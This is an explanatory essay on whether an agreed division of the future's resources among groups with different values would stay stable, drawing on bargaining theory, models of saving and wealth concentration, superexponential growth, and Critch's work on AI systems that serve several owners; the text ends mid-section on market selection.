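# Would a negotiated division of resources between value systems last?

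## What is divided, and what it would mean for the division to last

In a negotiated division of resources between value systems, groups with different ultimate values each take a share of the future's resources and use it as they think best. Most of the vocabulary comes from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting interests reach agreements. Writers on the long-term future have borrowed it partly because the resources could be vast. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. A companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argues that people probably won't converge on one view of how best to use these resources, even with superintelligent advice, and that a deal between groups that still disagree is the more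 realistic hope.

A deal on that scale would have to hold for millions or billions of years. Whether it could last that long is a separate question from whether it would be fair or whether the parties would sign it.

A *value holder* is a person, group or AI system that controls resources and uses them for its own ultimate aims. A *split* is an agreed division of resources among value holders, written as shares that sum to one. The future is a *mixture* if several value systems keep substantial shares, and an *endpoint* if a single value system holds nearly everything. If a split gives two parties half each, the future starts as a mixture, and the question is whether it remains one.

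### How a bargain fixes the split

The standard theory goes back to the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who could cooperate in more than one way, were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's tastes exactly. He gave each of them a utility function, a numerical scale for how much that person values each outcome, and set the scale to zero at the outcome where the two fail to cooperate. Economists now call this outcome the *disagreement point*.

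Nash then imposed four conditions on the result. No other available outcome may be better for both parties. If their situation is symmetrical, they must gain equally. Removing options they would not have picked must not change their choice. And because a utility scale has no natural unit, stretching one party's scale must not change what the parties physically do. The only rule that meets all four conditions is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

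Two value holders, A and B, divide one unit of resources, with x going to A and 1−x to B. A's utility equals its share, x, and B's equals the square root of its share, √(1−x). Both get zero without an agreement, so the Nash product is x·√(1−x). It is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and peaks in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2(1−x) = x, so x = 2/3. A therefore gets two thirds and B gets one third, which gives B a utility of √(1/3), about 58% of what B would get from owning everything. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through the same numbers for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country.

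A does better than B here, although the two bargain equally well. B cares a great deal about its first small portion and much less about its last, so it concedes more readily. Kıbrıs reports the general result that a party's payoff under the Nash solution rises when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, that is, when the opponent's utility function curves more sharply.

A simpler rule is *proportional division*, which sets each party's share in advance by some measure such as number of followers, wealth or power. If the measure is number of followers and A and B have equally many, each gets half. Nobody needs to know anyone's utility function. The two rules can give the same division. When both parties value every unit equally and have unequal bargaining power, a weighted version of the Nash solution gives each a share equal to its bargaining weight.

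Nash bargaining and proportional division both produce a mixture. The Nash product falls to zero if any party gains nothing, so maximising it leaves nobody out, and proportional division gives something to everyone who counts at all under the chosen measure. Maximising a single total can instead leave one party with almost nothing. Suppose a planner maximises the sum of A's and B's utilities, and B's gains from extra resources diminish while A's do not. With one unit of resources, A gets three quarters. With 100 units, B's share shrinks to one part in 400.

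| Rule | A's share of 1 unit | A's share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Proportional division, equal numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Largest sum of utilities | 3/4 | 399/400 |

If B also valued every unit equally, and the planner gave A's utility even slightly more weight, A would get everything. The same thing happens when the planner maximises total value according to one moral view. Forethought argues that if a view counts each parcel of resources independently, a single arrangement of matter yields the most value for the resources used, and the best possible outcome repeats that arrangement as often as resources allow. A planner with such a view has no reason to leave any resources to anyone else. Parties who could walk away would also have little reason to accept a rule that maximises total utility, because it takes no account of the disagreement point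 and can leave one of them worse off than with no deal.

### Linear and satiable values, and what they can trade

A in the example has *linear* values, so each further unit of resources adds the same utility. B has *satiable* values, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The first hundredth of the resources gives B a tenth of the utility of owning everything, and the last hundredth adds about half a percent. Some satiable views have a ceiling, beyond which more resources add nothing. By contrast, if the rivals of a linear view make no good use of their resources, an ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would achieve, on that view, only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future.

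Differences like this make trade possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), a philosophy paper, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its invented examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria starts to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul gives up meat. Each considers their sacrifice small and the gain large, and neither has changed their moral views.

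Forethought applies the idea to the cosmos. Suppose most people have fairly common-sense values and would see a flourishing civilisation in our galaxy as nearly the best possible outcome, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The first group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave all the other accessible galaxies to the second. Both groups would then get close to the best future they could have hoped for.

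The majority would keep one galaxy out of 20 billion. By the definitions above, such a future is very nearly an endpoint, even though the majority has lost almost nothing it cared about. Satiable values can therefore flourish on a share that looks negligible, provided the share is secure, and a record of shares alone would not show this.

Two linear views are harder to reconcile. Any resources that go to one could have served the other just as well, and Forethought considers mutual gains especially unlikely when both views also value later outcomes as much as earlier ones. The exception is a "hybrid good", a use of resources that serves both views. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similarity between views does not help much. Two people who prize worship but disagree about which god to worship have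 less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods in one act. Nobody knows how often good hybrids exist. If the best use of matter on each view is very specific, as Forethought expects, a compromise design will probably be poor by both standards.

Linear value holders can still gain from trade if resources differ in kind. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013), whose main concern is reducing suffering, imagines one faction that wants paperclips and another that wants happy simulated minds. The first needs planets with iron and carbon and the second needs stars for energy, so they can swap. Value holders may also prefer different locations or want to use their resources at different times. The size of these gains would depend on how specialised each party's needs are.

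The size of the gains affects whether a split lasts. B would lose a lot if its deal with A collapsed. Two linear value holders with no hybrid good and nothing to swap have much less to lose, so something else has to keep them to their agreement.

### When compromise beats fighting for everything

Parties who fail to agree may fight, and one of them may win, so the disagreement point may not be zero, even though zero simplifies the arithmetic. Tomasik describes two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would give the winner control of the future. One faction is deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. The other is animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so at even odds each side's expected value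 from the race is 50.

Now suppose they agree to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer and to keep some copies of everything. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. The ecologists and the welfarists might both rate this at 60. Each side would then have a certain 60 instead of an expected 50.

On a graph with one side's value on each axis, the results of fighting lie on a straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. The odds of winning determine the point on that line. The possible compromises lie on a curve. If the curve bulges above the line, some compromise is better for both sides than fighting, whatever the odds.

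The formula Tomasik uses to illustrate the curve also describes A and B, with utilities multiplied by 100, so his results apply to them. At even odds, A and B each expect 0.5 from a fight. A will accept any share above one half, and B will accept any share above one quarter, because B values a quarter at √(1/4) = 0.5. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between a half and three quarters to fighting. The Nash solution gives A about 63%, compared with 67% when disagreement was worth nothing to either side. At odds of 80 to 20 in A's favour, Tomasik's table gives bargained utilities of roughly 88 for A and 34 for B. B would get only about a ninth of the resources, well below its one-in-five chance of winning, but would value that share at a third of total victory.

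The curve does not always bulge. If a paperclip maker has twice the power of a staple maker, and neither cares about the other's product, a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third is worth as much to each as a lottery for everything at those odds. The curve then coincides with the line. Some value holders would prefer the lottery. Tomasik's example is an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A guaranteed half of all matter gives this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all matter gives it half on average. He thinks such agents are rare. An agreement with one would be fragile from the start, because the agent would always be looking for another party willing to gamble for resources.

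Fighting does damage, which gives both sides another reason to settle, whatever the shape of their values. Two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could instead take 50 each and avoid injury. If a war would destroy a tenth of the resources, two linear value holders have that tenth to gain from peace, and this gain can be the basis for their bargain.

In all of these cases, each party's share depends in large part on its odds of winning. Tomasik says plainly that a compromise gives more to those with more power, whatever our intuitions about fairness. So if the odds change after the agreement is signed, what each party could get by breaking it changes too.

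### Three things that could stay fixed

People who say that a split has lasted may mean different things by it, and the differences are large enough to reverse the answer.

The most familiar measure is the share of resources each party owns now. If A owned two thirds at the start and still owns two thirds after a billion years, the division has lasted by this measure.

A second measure applies when the parties pool their resources and follow a joint plan. Under standard conditions, any efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and the weight on a party's utility is its *Pareto weight*. For the split of two thirds to one third, A's weight is about 0.87 for every 1 of B's. This ratio means little on its own because it depends on the units in which we write the utilities, but it is meaningful if the weights stay constant over time. Constant weights are compatible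 with a dramatic change in ownership. If the resources grow from 1 unit to 100 while the weights stay fixed, the plan still assigns B a third of a unit. B is exactly as well off as before, but by the first measure its share has fallen from one third to one part in 300.

The third measure is each party's share of all the resources that anyone ever uses. Suppose A owns two thirds of a fixed stock and B owns one third. B uses up its third within the first million years, while A waits. From then on A owns everything that remains, so ownership has reached an endpoint. But over the whole of history, A will have used two thirds and B one third, as they agreed. B got its due if it wanted a certain total of good things, whenever they occur, but the agreement failed if B wanted its values to have a presence in every age.

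### Why a split might stay put

One reason a division might last is that no party expects to gain from reopening the deal, even though A would always like more. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to keep it at every date without an outside enforcer. A and B both prefer to keep a split of 63 to 37 when each is equally likely to win a fight. If A's odds later rise to 80%, A can expect 0.8 from a fight against 0.63 from the deal, and the agreement needs other support.

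The division may also last because nobody can change it. Distance might make conquest hopeless, or the parties might have bound themselves irreversibly. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Such a division can last even if every party has come to regret it.

Changes can also cancel out. Value holder A might win converts in one region and lose as many in another. Chance alone will not keep the shares stable, because random gains and losses accumulate, as a gambler's do, and a value holder whose share reaches zero has nothing left to win it back with. For the split to hold, something has to push a share back up when it falls.

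How much the parties need these mechanisms depends on when they divide the resources. Tomasik argues that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could take separate regions, or they could agree on one compromise design and send it everywhere, so that none would be tempted to settle more than its share. But he cautions that a bargain made at the start works forever only if the parties' goals also stay the same, and he doubts that learning digital agents can keep their goals intact for billions of years. A region could keep the same owner but stop serving the values it was assigned to, because the owner's goals had changed.

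The forces that can move a split are:

- unequal saving and growth, when a patient value holder, who discounts later outcomes little, invests what an impatient one spends;
- bets between parties who hold different beliefs about the future;
- selection for values whose holders expand faster;
- repeated bargaining, since the Nash solution depends on the date at which the parties apply it;
- new value holders, copies and converts;
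- shifts of power, and the threats that a stronger party can make.

Those that can hold it in place are:

- limits of space and energy, which cap what anyone can gain by growing;
- territory that is much cheaper to hold than to take;
- enforcement, by treaty or by AI systems that the parties build for the purpose.

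## Unequal saving and growth

Suppose A and B each receive half of the resources and both keep the agreement. A reinvests slightly more of its income than B does, so A's holdings grow slightly faster. After enough time, A owns nearly everything, even though it never took anything from B.

### How a small gap compounds

Call the two holdings W_A and W_B, and let them grow at yearly rates g_A and g_B. After t years, A's holdings have grown by a factor of e^(g_A·t) and B's by a factor of e^(g_B·t). Dividing one by the other gives the odds between them:

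W_A(t) / W_B(t) = [W_A(0) / W_B(0)] × e^(Δg·t), where Δg = g_A − g_B.

The difference between two parties' growth rates determines how quickly the ratio of their resources changes. The ratio changes about as fast when they grow at 30% and 29% a year as when they grow at 2% and 1%.

A 50:50 division starts at odds of 1, and the odds reach 99 when Δg·t equals the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. A gap of 0.1 percentage points a year therefore takes about 4,600 years to turn 50:50 into 99:1, and a gap of one point takes about 460.

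| Gap in growth rates | Years to 90:10 | Years to 99:1 | Years to 999,999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points a year | 22,000 | 46,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.1 points a year | 2,200 | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1 point a year | 220 | 460 | 1,380 |

The original split makes little difference to the eventual outcome. If B starts with only a third of resources but grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than A, it catches up after about 700 years and holds 99% after about 5,300. If A bargains for a larger share at the start, it delays B's dominance by a few centuries.

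A 50:50 split would stay within 99:1 for a billion years only if the two average growth rates matched to within half a millionth of a percentage point. Two independent investors would be very unlikely to match that closely by chance. Space and energy will run short long before a billion years of compound growth have passed, but drifting to 99:1 would take only a few thousand years.

A holder that earns a return r on its assets and reinvests a fraction s of that income grows at the rate s × r. At a return of 5%, a party that reinvests 80% grows by 4% a year and one that reinvests 60% grows by 3%, a gap of one point. At a return of 50%, the same reinvestment rates produce a gap of ten points, and an equal split becomes 99:1 in 46 years. Higher returns for everyone therefore make the shares diverge faster, even if saving rates don't change.

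Parties can also earn different returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on wealth after full automation, cites Thomas Piketty's evidence that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to large funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. If returns rise with wealth, a 50:50 split is unstable even between parties that save at the same rate, because whoever gets slightly ahead then earns a higher return.

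### Patience and the ownership of capital

Economists have long suspected that patience determines who ends up owning the capital. The argument goes back to the last two pages of Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

Ramsey compares the interest rate with a family's discount rate, which is how much less it values enjoyment for each year of delay. If the interest rate is higher, the family saves and its consumption rises over time. If the discount rate is higher, the family runs down its capital, borrows what it can and ends up near subsistence. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate never changes, the wealth of some households shrinks to nothing or to subsistence, while the wealth of the others grows without limit.

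Ramsey then asked where a whole society would settle. He assumed that:

- families live forever, and each has a constant discount rate, which differs from family to family;
- the amount of labour is fixed, so total income depends only on the amount of capital, and the interest rate is what one more unit of capital adds to income;
- some finite income gives a family the greatest utility it could conceive of, which Ramsey called bliss;
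- nobody can live on less than a certain minimum.

Society reaches equilibrium only when every family's wealth has stopped changing. Families with discount rates below the interest rate keep saving until they reach bliss, while those with higher discount rates run down their wealth until they reach the minimum. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

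His bliss point means that every family's values can be fully satisfied. Several families with quite different aims can all be patient enough to reach bliss, and once there they have no reason to outgrow one another, so the outcome among the thrifty is a mixture of aims.

The mixture disappears if nobody is ever satisfied. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that the most patient household owns all the capital in the long-run steady state. In his model, households live forever and always want to consume more. Each maximizes a discounted sum of its utility over time, with a constant discount factor that differs between households. (A discount factor of 0.99 means that a unit of utility next period counts 0.99 times as much as a unit now.) Capital has diminishing returns, and no household can borrow against its future wages.

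To see why, suppose A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.98. A wants to accumulate capital as long as it returns more than 1.01% per period, while B wants to only if it returns more than 2.04%. If the return starts at 3%, both save, capital becomes more plentiful, and the return falls. Once it drops below 2.04%, B starts to sell while A keeps buying. The return settles only when it reaches 1.01%, and by then B has sold everything. If B's factor were 0.9899, B would still end up selling everything, but it would take much longer.

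B still earns wages in Becker's steady state. Trammell and Patel put capital's historical share of national income in developed countries at between 20% and 40%, which leaves most income to labour. So Becker's result describes who eventually owns the capital, but both sides can keep consuming resources for as long as labour is worth paying for.

### When both parties agree to the drift

An efficient agreement can plan for A's gain, so the gain need not mean that the agreement has failed. Suppose a fixed amount of resources arrives each period and the parties decide today how to divide it at every future date. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Their discount factors are again 0.99 and 0.98.

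Under an efficient plan with constant Pareto weights, one more unit of consumption must, at every date, add as much to the weighted sum of discounted utilities whether A or B receives it. Otherwise the planner could improve the plan by moving a unit across. With weights λ_A and λ_B, and consumption c_A and c_B in period t, this condition is

λ_A × 0.99^t / c_A = λ_B × 0.98^t / c_B,

which gives

c_A / c_B = (λ_A / λ_B) × (0.99 / 0.98)^t.

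The ratio rises by about 1% per period. If the parties consume equal amounts at the start, it reaches 99:1 after about 453 periods.

Under this plan, B takes its share earlier than A does. B's claim is worth only a third of the total at the prices at which the parties would trade present for future resources. But with logarithmic utility, B's discount factor of 0.98 leads it to spend 2% of its wealth in the first period, while A's factor of 0.99 leads it to spend 1%. Since B has half of A's wealth, the two consume the same amount at first. B consumes more than a third of the resources for the first 68 periods and less than a third after that.

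Both parties prefer this plan to a split that gives B a third of the resources in every period. For B, the plan is worth about as much as a 10% increase in that third, while A's gain is worth about 2%. Judged from the start, B gives up almost nothing, because it gives utility 453 periods away only about a ten-thousandth of the weight it gives utility now.

The Pareto weights never change, but over all of history B consumes only about as much as arrives in 68 periods, while A's total consumption has no limit. B has no reason to object if it is as impatient as its discount factor implies, but whoever holds B's values in period 453 must live on what is left.

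### What can keep the less patient party in

The results of Ramsey and Becker depend on each household's discount rate staying the same however rich it becomes. Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, allowed patience to fall as consumption rises, which can stabilise a split. In a simple example, A's discount rate is 1% plus two percentage points times its share of resources, and B's is 2% plus two points times its own share. When A has 75% and B has 25%, both discount the future at 2.5%. If A's share rises above 75%, A becomes less patient than B and its share falls back. The reverse happens if A's share drops below 75%.

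However, human saving habits give little reason to expect such a correction. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the rich save more than the poor, and add that this holds all the way up the income distribution. The rich could save more without being more patient, but the theory depends on wealth making people save less, and so far wealth seems to go with saving more.

The arrival of new households can also allow less patient households to keep owning capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model a growing population in which each new household lives forever but starts with no wealth. When capital and labour are substitutes, the economy has a single long-run pattern. Either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or others keep some of it.

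The parties could instead write a correction into the agreement, such as a wealth tax whose proceeds are redistributed. The correction has to come from how the proceeds are divided, because taxing everyone's wealth at the same rate lowers both growth rates equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If A's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than B's, and the proceeds of a yearly 1% tax on both are returned in equal halves, A's share of the total settles at about 71%. With a 0.1% tax it settles at about 95%, so even a small permanent transfer can keep B's share from shrinking to nothing.

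These figures assume that B invests the transfers as it invests the rest of its wealth. If B expects the transfers and spends them, they support its consumption, but its capital still shrinks. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that under a flat consumption tax whose revenue the state pays out in equal lump sums, capital still becomes completely concentrated in the limit. They argue that to keep ownership itself spread out, a tax code must take a larger proportion of large fortunes than of small ones.

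Owners of capital can also move it out of reach. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing capital in place but puts all new investment in the other country. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, and at 100%, after a year. Technology might also let owners put productive capital in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction. A correction therefore needs the cooperation of every place capital could go.

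Spending rules directly affect how fast wealth grows. American law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 5% and spends 5% stops growing, but one that earns 50% and spends 5% still grows by 45%. Trammell and Patel expect returns far above 5% after full automation, so they consider the current minimum close to meaningless. They suggest that governments could impose a higher minimum on rich individuals, and perhaps a maximum on the poor, who might otherwise spend assets that they and their heirs will always need.

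The parties could set one reinvestment rate for everybody, and their resources would then grow at the same rate if their returns were also equal. But they would have to agree on what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel warn that some people might meet a minimum spending requirement by paying for things close to investment, such as research. A party whose ultimate aim is to build or discover things would have an honest reason to do the same.

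### Drift by chance

Shares can also drift when both parties are equally thrifty. If A and B have the same average growth rate, but each one's growth varies independently around it, typically by ten percentage points in a given year, the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. Its typical step is about 0.14 a year (0.10 × √2), and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time.

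After 1,000 years this distance is about 4.5, close to the 4.6 that separates 50:50 from 99:1. The chance that one side holds more than 99% is then about 30%.

| Years | Chance that one side holds over 99% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% |

Nobody can predict which side it will be. Mathematically, the lead would keep changing hands, after longer and longer waits, because no share ever falls to exactly zero. In practice, a party with a trillionth of the resources may be unable to run a single factory, in which case good luck can no longer help it recover.

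The effect of a steady gap in growth rates increases in proportion to time. The typical effect of random shocks increases more slowly, so the gap eventually matters more. With shocks of this size, a gap of one percentage point takes 200 years to match their typical effect. A gap of 0.1 points takes 20,000 years, and until then the shocks matter more than the difference in saving.

Research on random growth supports the same conclusion. *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) models households that are equally patient and able but whose investments carry independent risks. Without redistribution, wealth in the model concentrates at the top over time. *Wealth Condensation in a Simple Model of Economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000) combines random gains with exchange between individuals. When exchange is limited, a few individuals can come to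 hold much of the wealth, and more exchange spreads it out.

A and B could remove this source of drift by pooling their risks. Each would trade part of its own assets for a claim on the other's until both held the same mix. Every shock would then change both holdings by the same percentage and leave the odds unchanged. With equal halves, pooling would also reduce the typical yearly shock from 10% to about 7%. But the luckier party would have to keep paying the other, and after a long run of luck it could save a great deal by stopping.

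Different attitudes to risk can create a systematic gap in wealth, even when everyone faces the same odds. Suppose players can repeatedly take a bet that they have a 60% chance of winning, and that they either gain or lose the amount they stake. A player who stakes a fifth of its wealth each round grows by about 2% a round in the long run. A player who stakes two fifths has a higher expected wealth, but in the typical case it shrinks by about 0.2% a round because its compounded losses outweigh its gains. If the two start with equal wealth, the ratio between them typically reaches 99:1 after about 200 rounds.

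Staking a fifth follows the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that if investors save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, and some of them invest in an approximately Kelly-like way, the probability that this group owns at least 99% of everything approaches 1 over time. The same holds for any other share below 100%. A holder of linear values who tried to maximise expected resources in the bet above would stake everything each round, and would have about a one in 27,000 chance of surviving 20 rounds.

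### Wealth after full automation

Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars, inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. People need both tools and hands to produce things. When the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so part of the gain goes to workers. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the American economy.

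They expect this correction to fail once robots and AI can do all the work that production needs. Additional capital would no longer need human workers to be productive, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. In Becker's model, the impatient household would lose the wages that had given it a lasting share of income, and the patient household, which ends up owning all the capital, would also end up with nearly all the income.

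Even then, shares would stay fixed if everyone faced the same tax rate, had no wealth shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Any lasting difference in saving or returns would push inequality higher.

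New competitors and wasteful heirs would also break up fewer old fortunes. Today a founder without inherited wealth can build a company that overtakes established ones, but this ends when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Heirs may still squander a fortune, but they could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to restrict what their heirs can do with the fortune, using trusts or AI systems that can commit to a policy more firmly than people can. In their view, the future would belong to those who start out richest, are most patient, invest in the most Kelly-like way, and are most able to commit to staying patient and investing that way.

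The economist Brian Albrecht discusses two of Trammell and Patel's claims in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026): that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The claim about labour matters more for a negotiated split, because if people keep paying for some kinds of work that machines cannot replace, a party that has spent all its capital can still sell its labour. Past evidence on how easily capital replaces labour cannot settle whether they will, since Trammell and Patel accept that evidence and argue that the technology will change.

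One commenter on the essay doubts that the heirs of today's rich would win, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and owners who know little about them cannot simply buy a share of everything. The commenter expects AIs to have better information and end up with the capital, while the human share falls to roughly zero. The commenter also objects that the essay treats preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. If either objection is right, saving and investment would still concentrate wealth, but the winner might be a value holder that never signed the original agreement, or one that no longer cares about the aims for which it received its share.

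### When the larger economy grows faster

In the cases so far, parties with the same habits and the same luck have kept the same shares. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a case in which their shares would change. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then become *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

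In his illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A and B save the same fraction of their income and have equal luck, but A starts with two thirds of world output and B with one third. A grows twice as fast as B at first, and the difference in their growth rates widens. By the time A has 99% of the total, B has not even doubled in size.

The curve applies to economies that do not trade. If the smaller ones trade with each other, they grow as a bloc. The United States now has about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the other countries could outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would bring the United States to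 about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs. But if output eventually doubles every few weeks or months, the leader could recover quickly.

He takes more seriously the objection that countries that are behind can copy technologies the leader had to invent. This has often let them grow faster than the leader. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would become much easier once AIs do the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets.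 On that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

A winning bloc might not hold together either. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Forethought doubts that fear of setting a precedent would be enough to stop a single country from outgrowing the others, because its government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. Forethought has the same doubt about a bloc held together by a shared ideology.

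For parties that want their split to last, free trade and shared technology would partly substitute for a tax. Growth rates can differ less among holders who trade in one economy and use the same methods, although differences in saving remain.

A lead that comes only from better technology should also fade once everyone reaches the limits of what technology can do. But a leader could make it permanent by claiming resources in space while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would still have that energy after the others caught up in technology. If the parties divided these resources in advance, a temporary difference in growth would not determine who owns them.

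## Agreements that move the shares because the parties hold different beliefs

Two parties may also agree to let their shares change because each expects to gain from the change. If A thinks an event is likely and B thinks it is unlikely, A will accept a smaller share if the event doesn't happen in return for a larger one if it does, and B will accept the reverse. Both would expect to do worse under an agreement without such bets. But one party loses once the outcome is known, and after many bets it may have lost nearly everything.

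### Why an efficient agreement contains bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what two parties, such as two countries, should want from a powerful AI system they own jointly. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

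If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. Cutting the cake in half is not Pareto optimal, because both Alice and Bob expect more from the policy that depends on color.

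A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities could not carry out the bet, because no fixed weights would let both Alice and Bob expect a utility of 27. With equal weights, it would always split the cake in half, because that scores 20, while giving either person the whole cake scores 15. If Alice's weight were more than twice Bob's, it would always give her the whole cake.

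### How the priorities change

Critch starts from the fact that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B],

where w_A and w_B are the parties' Pareto weights at the start, and each expected utility uses that party's own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is a sum over all the histories of observations that the machine might have. For each history h, she multiplies the probability she gives it, P_A(h), by the utility she would expect after it. What the machine does after h affects only the terms for h. So, once it has observed h, it should choose the action that maximises

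w_A × P_A(h) × E_A[U_A | h] + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B[U_B | h].

The machine therefore has to judge Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's interests by Bob's, even when it could make a better estimate itself. It also has to multiply each party's priority by the probability that party gave to what the machine observed. These probabilities take the machine's actions as given, so neither party gains priority by predicting what the machine will do.

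When the cake looks red, Alice's priority is nine times Bob's and she gets all of it. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the ratio would have been 1.5, and the robot would have cut the cake in half, because the bet would have been worth 18 to each of them and sharing is worth 20. Satiable values make large bets unattractive unless the disagreement is large. If half a cake were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, Alice and Bob would stake the whole cake on any disagreement, however small.

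When the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, so the weights stay constant, as they did for the parties who differed only in patience.

Suppose the machine observes ten separate events, and Alice gave each a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave each 0.6. Each event multiplies Alice's priority relative to Bob's by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so ten events multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If both have logarithmic utility and started with equal priority, Alice now gets 98% of whatever the machine divides next. The effect would be larger for the earlier pair, where A's utility is linear in resources and B's is their square root. B's share would fall from one third to about one part in 10,000.

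Alice gains this much only because all ten events happened. Had some of them failed to happen, her confidence would have cost her.

| Events that happened, out of 10 | Alice's priority relative to Bob's | Alice's share (logarithmic utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 98% |
| 9 | 9.6 | 91% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.04 | 4% |

If such events really happen 90% of the time, the shares typically reach 99:1 in Alice's favor after about 20 events. If they happen 60% of the time, the shares typically reach 99:1 in Bob's favor after about 15.

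The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The machine acts as if it were unsure whether it was in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and her values correct, or one where Bob's are. Critch suggests that a person who worked this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. But Alice's values gained priority because she forecast well, which a person can do whatever their values are.

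### Markets that favour accurate forecasters

A and B can make the same bets without a jointly owned machine. In a *complete market*, people can trade a claim on every possible event, which pays out if that event occurs. Under standard conditions, this trade leads to an efficient allocation. Milton Friedman argued that traders with bad forecasts would keep losing money until they disappeared, which economists call the *market selection hypothesis*.

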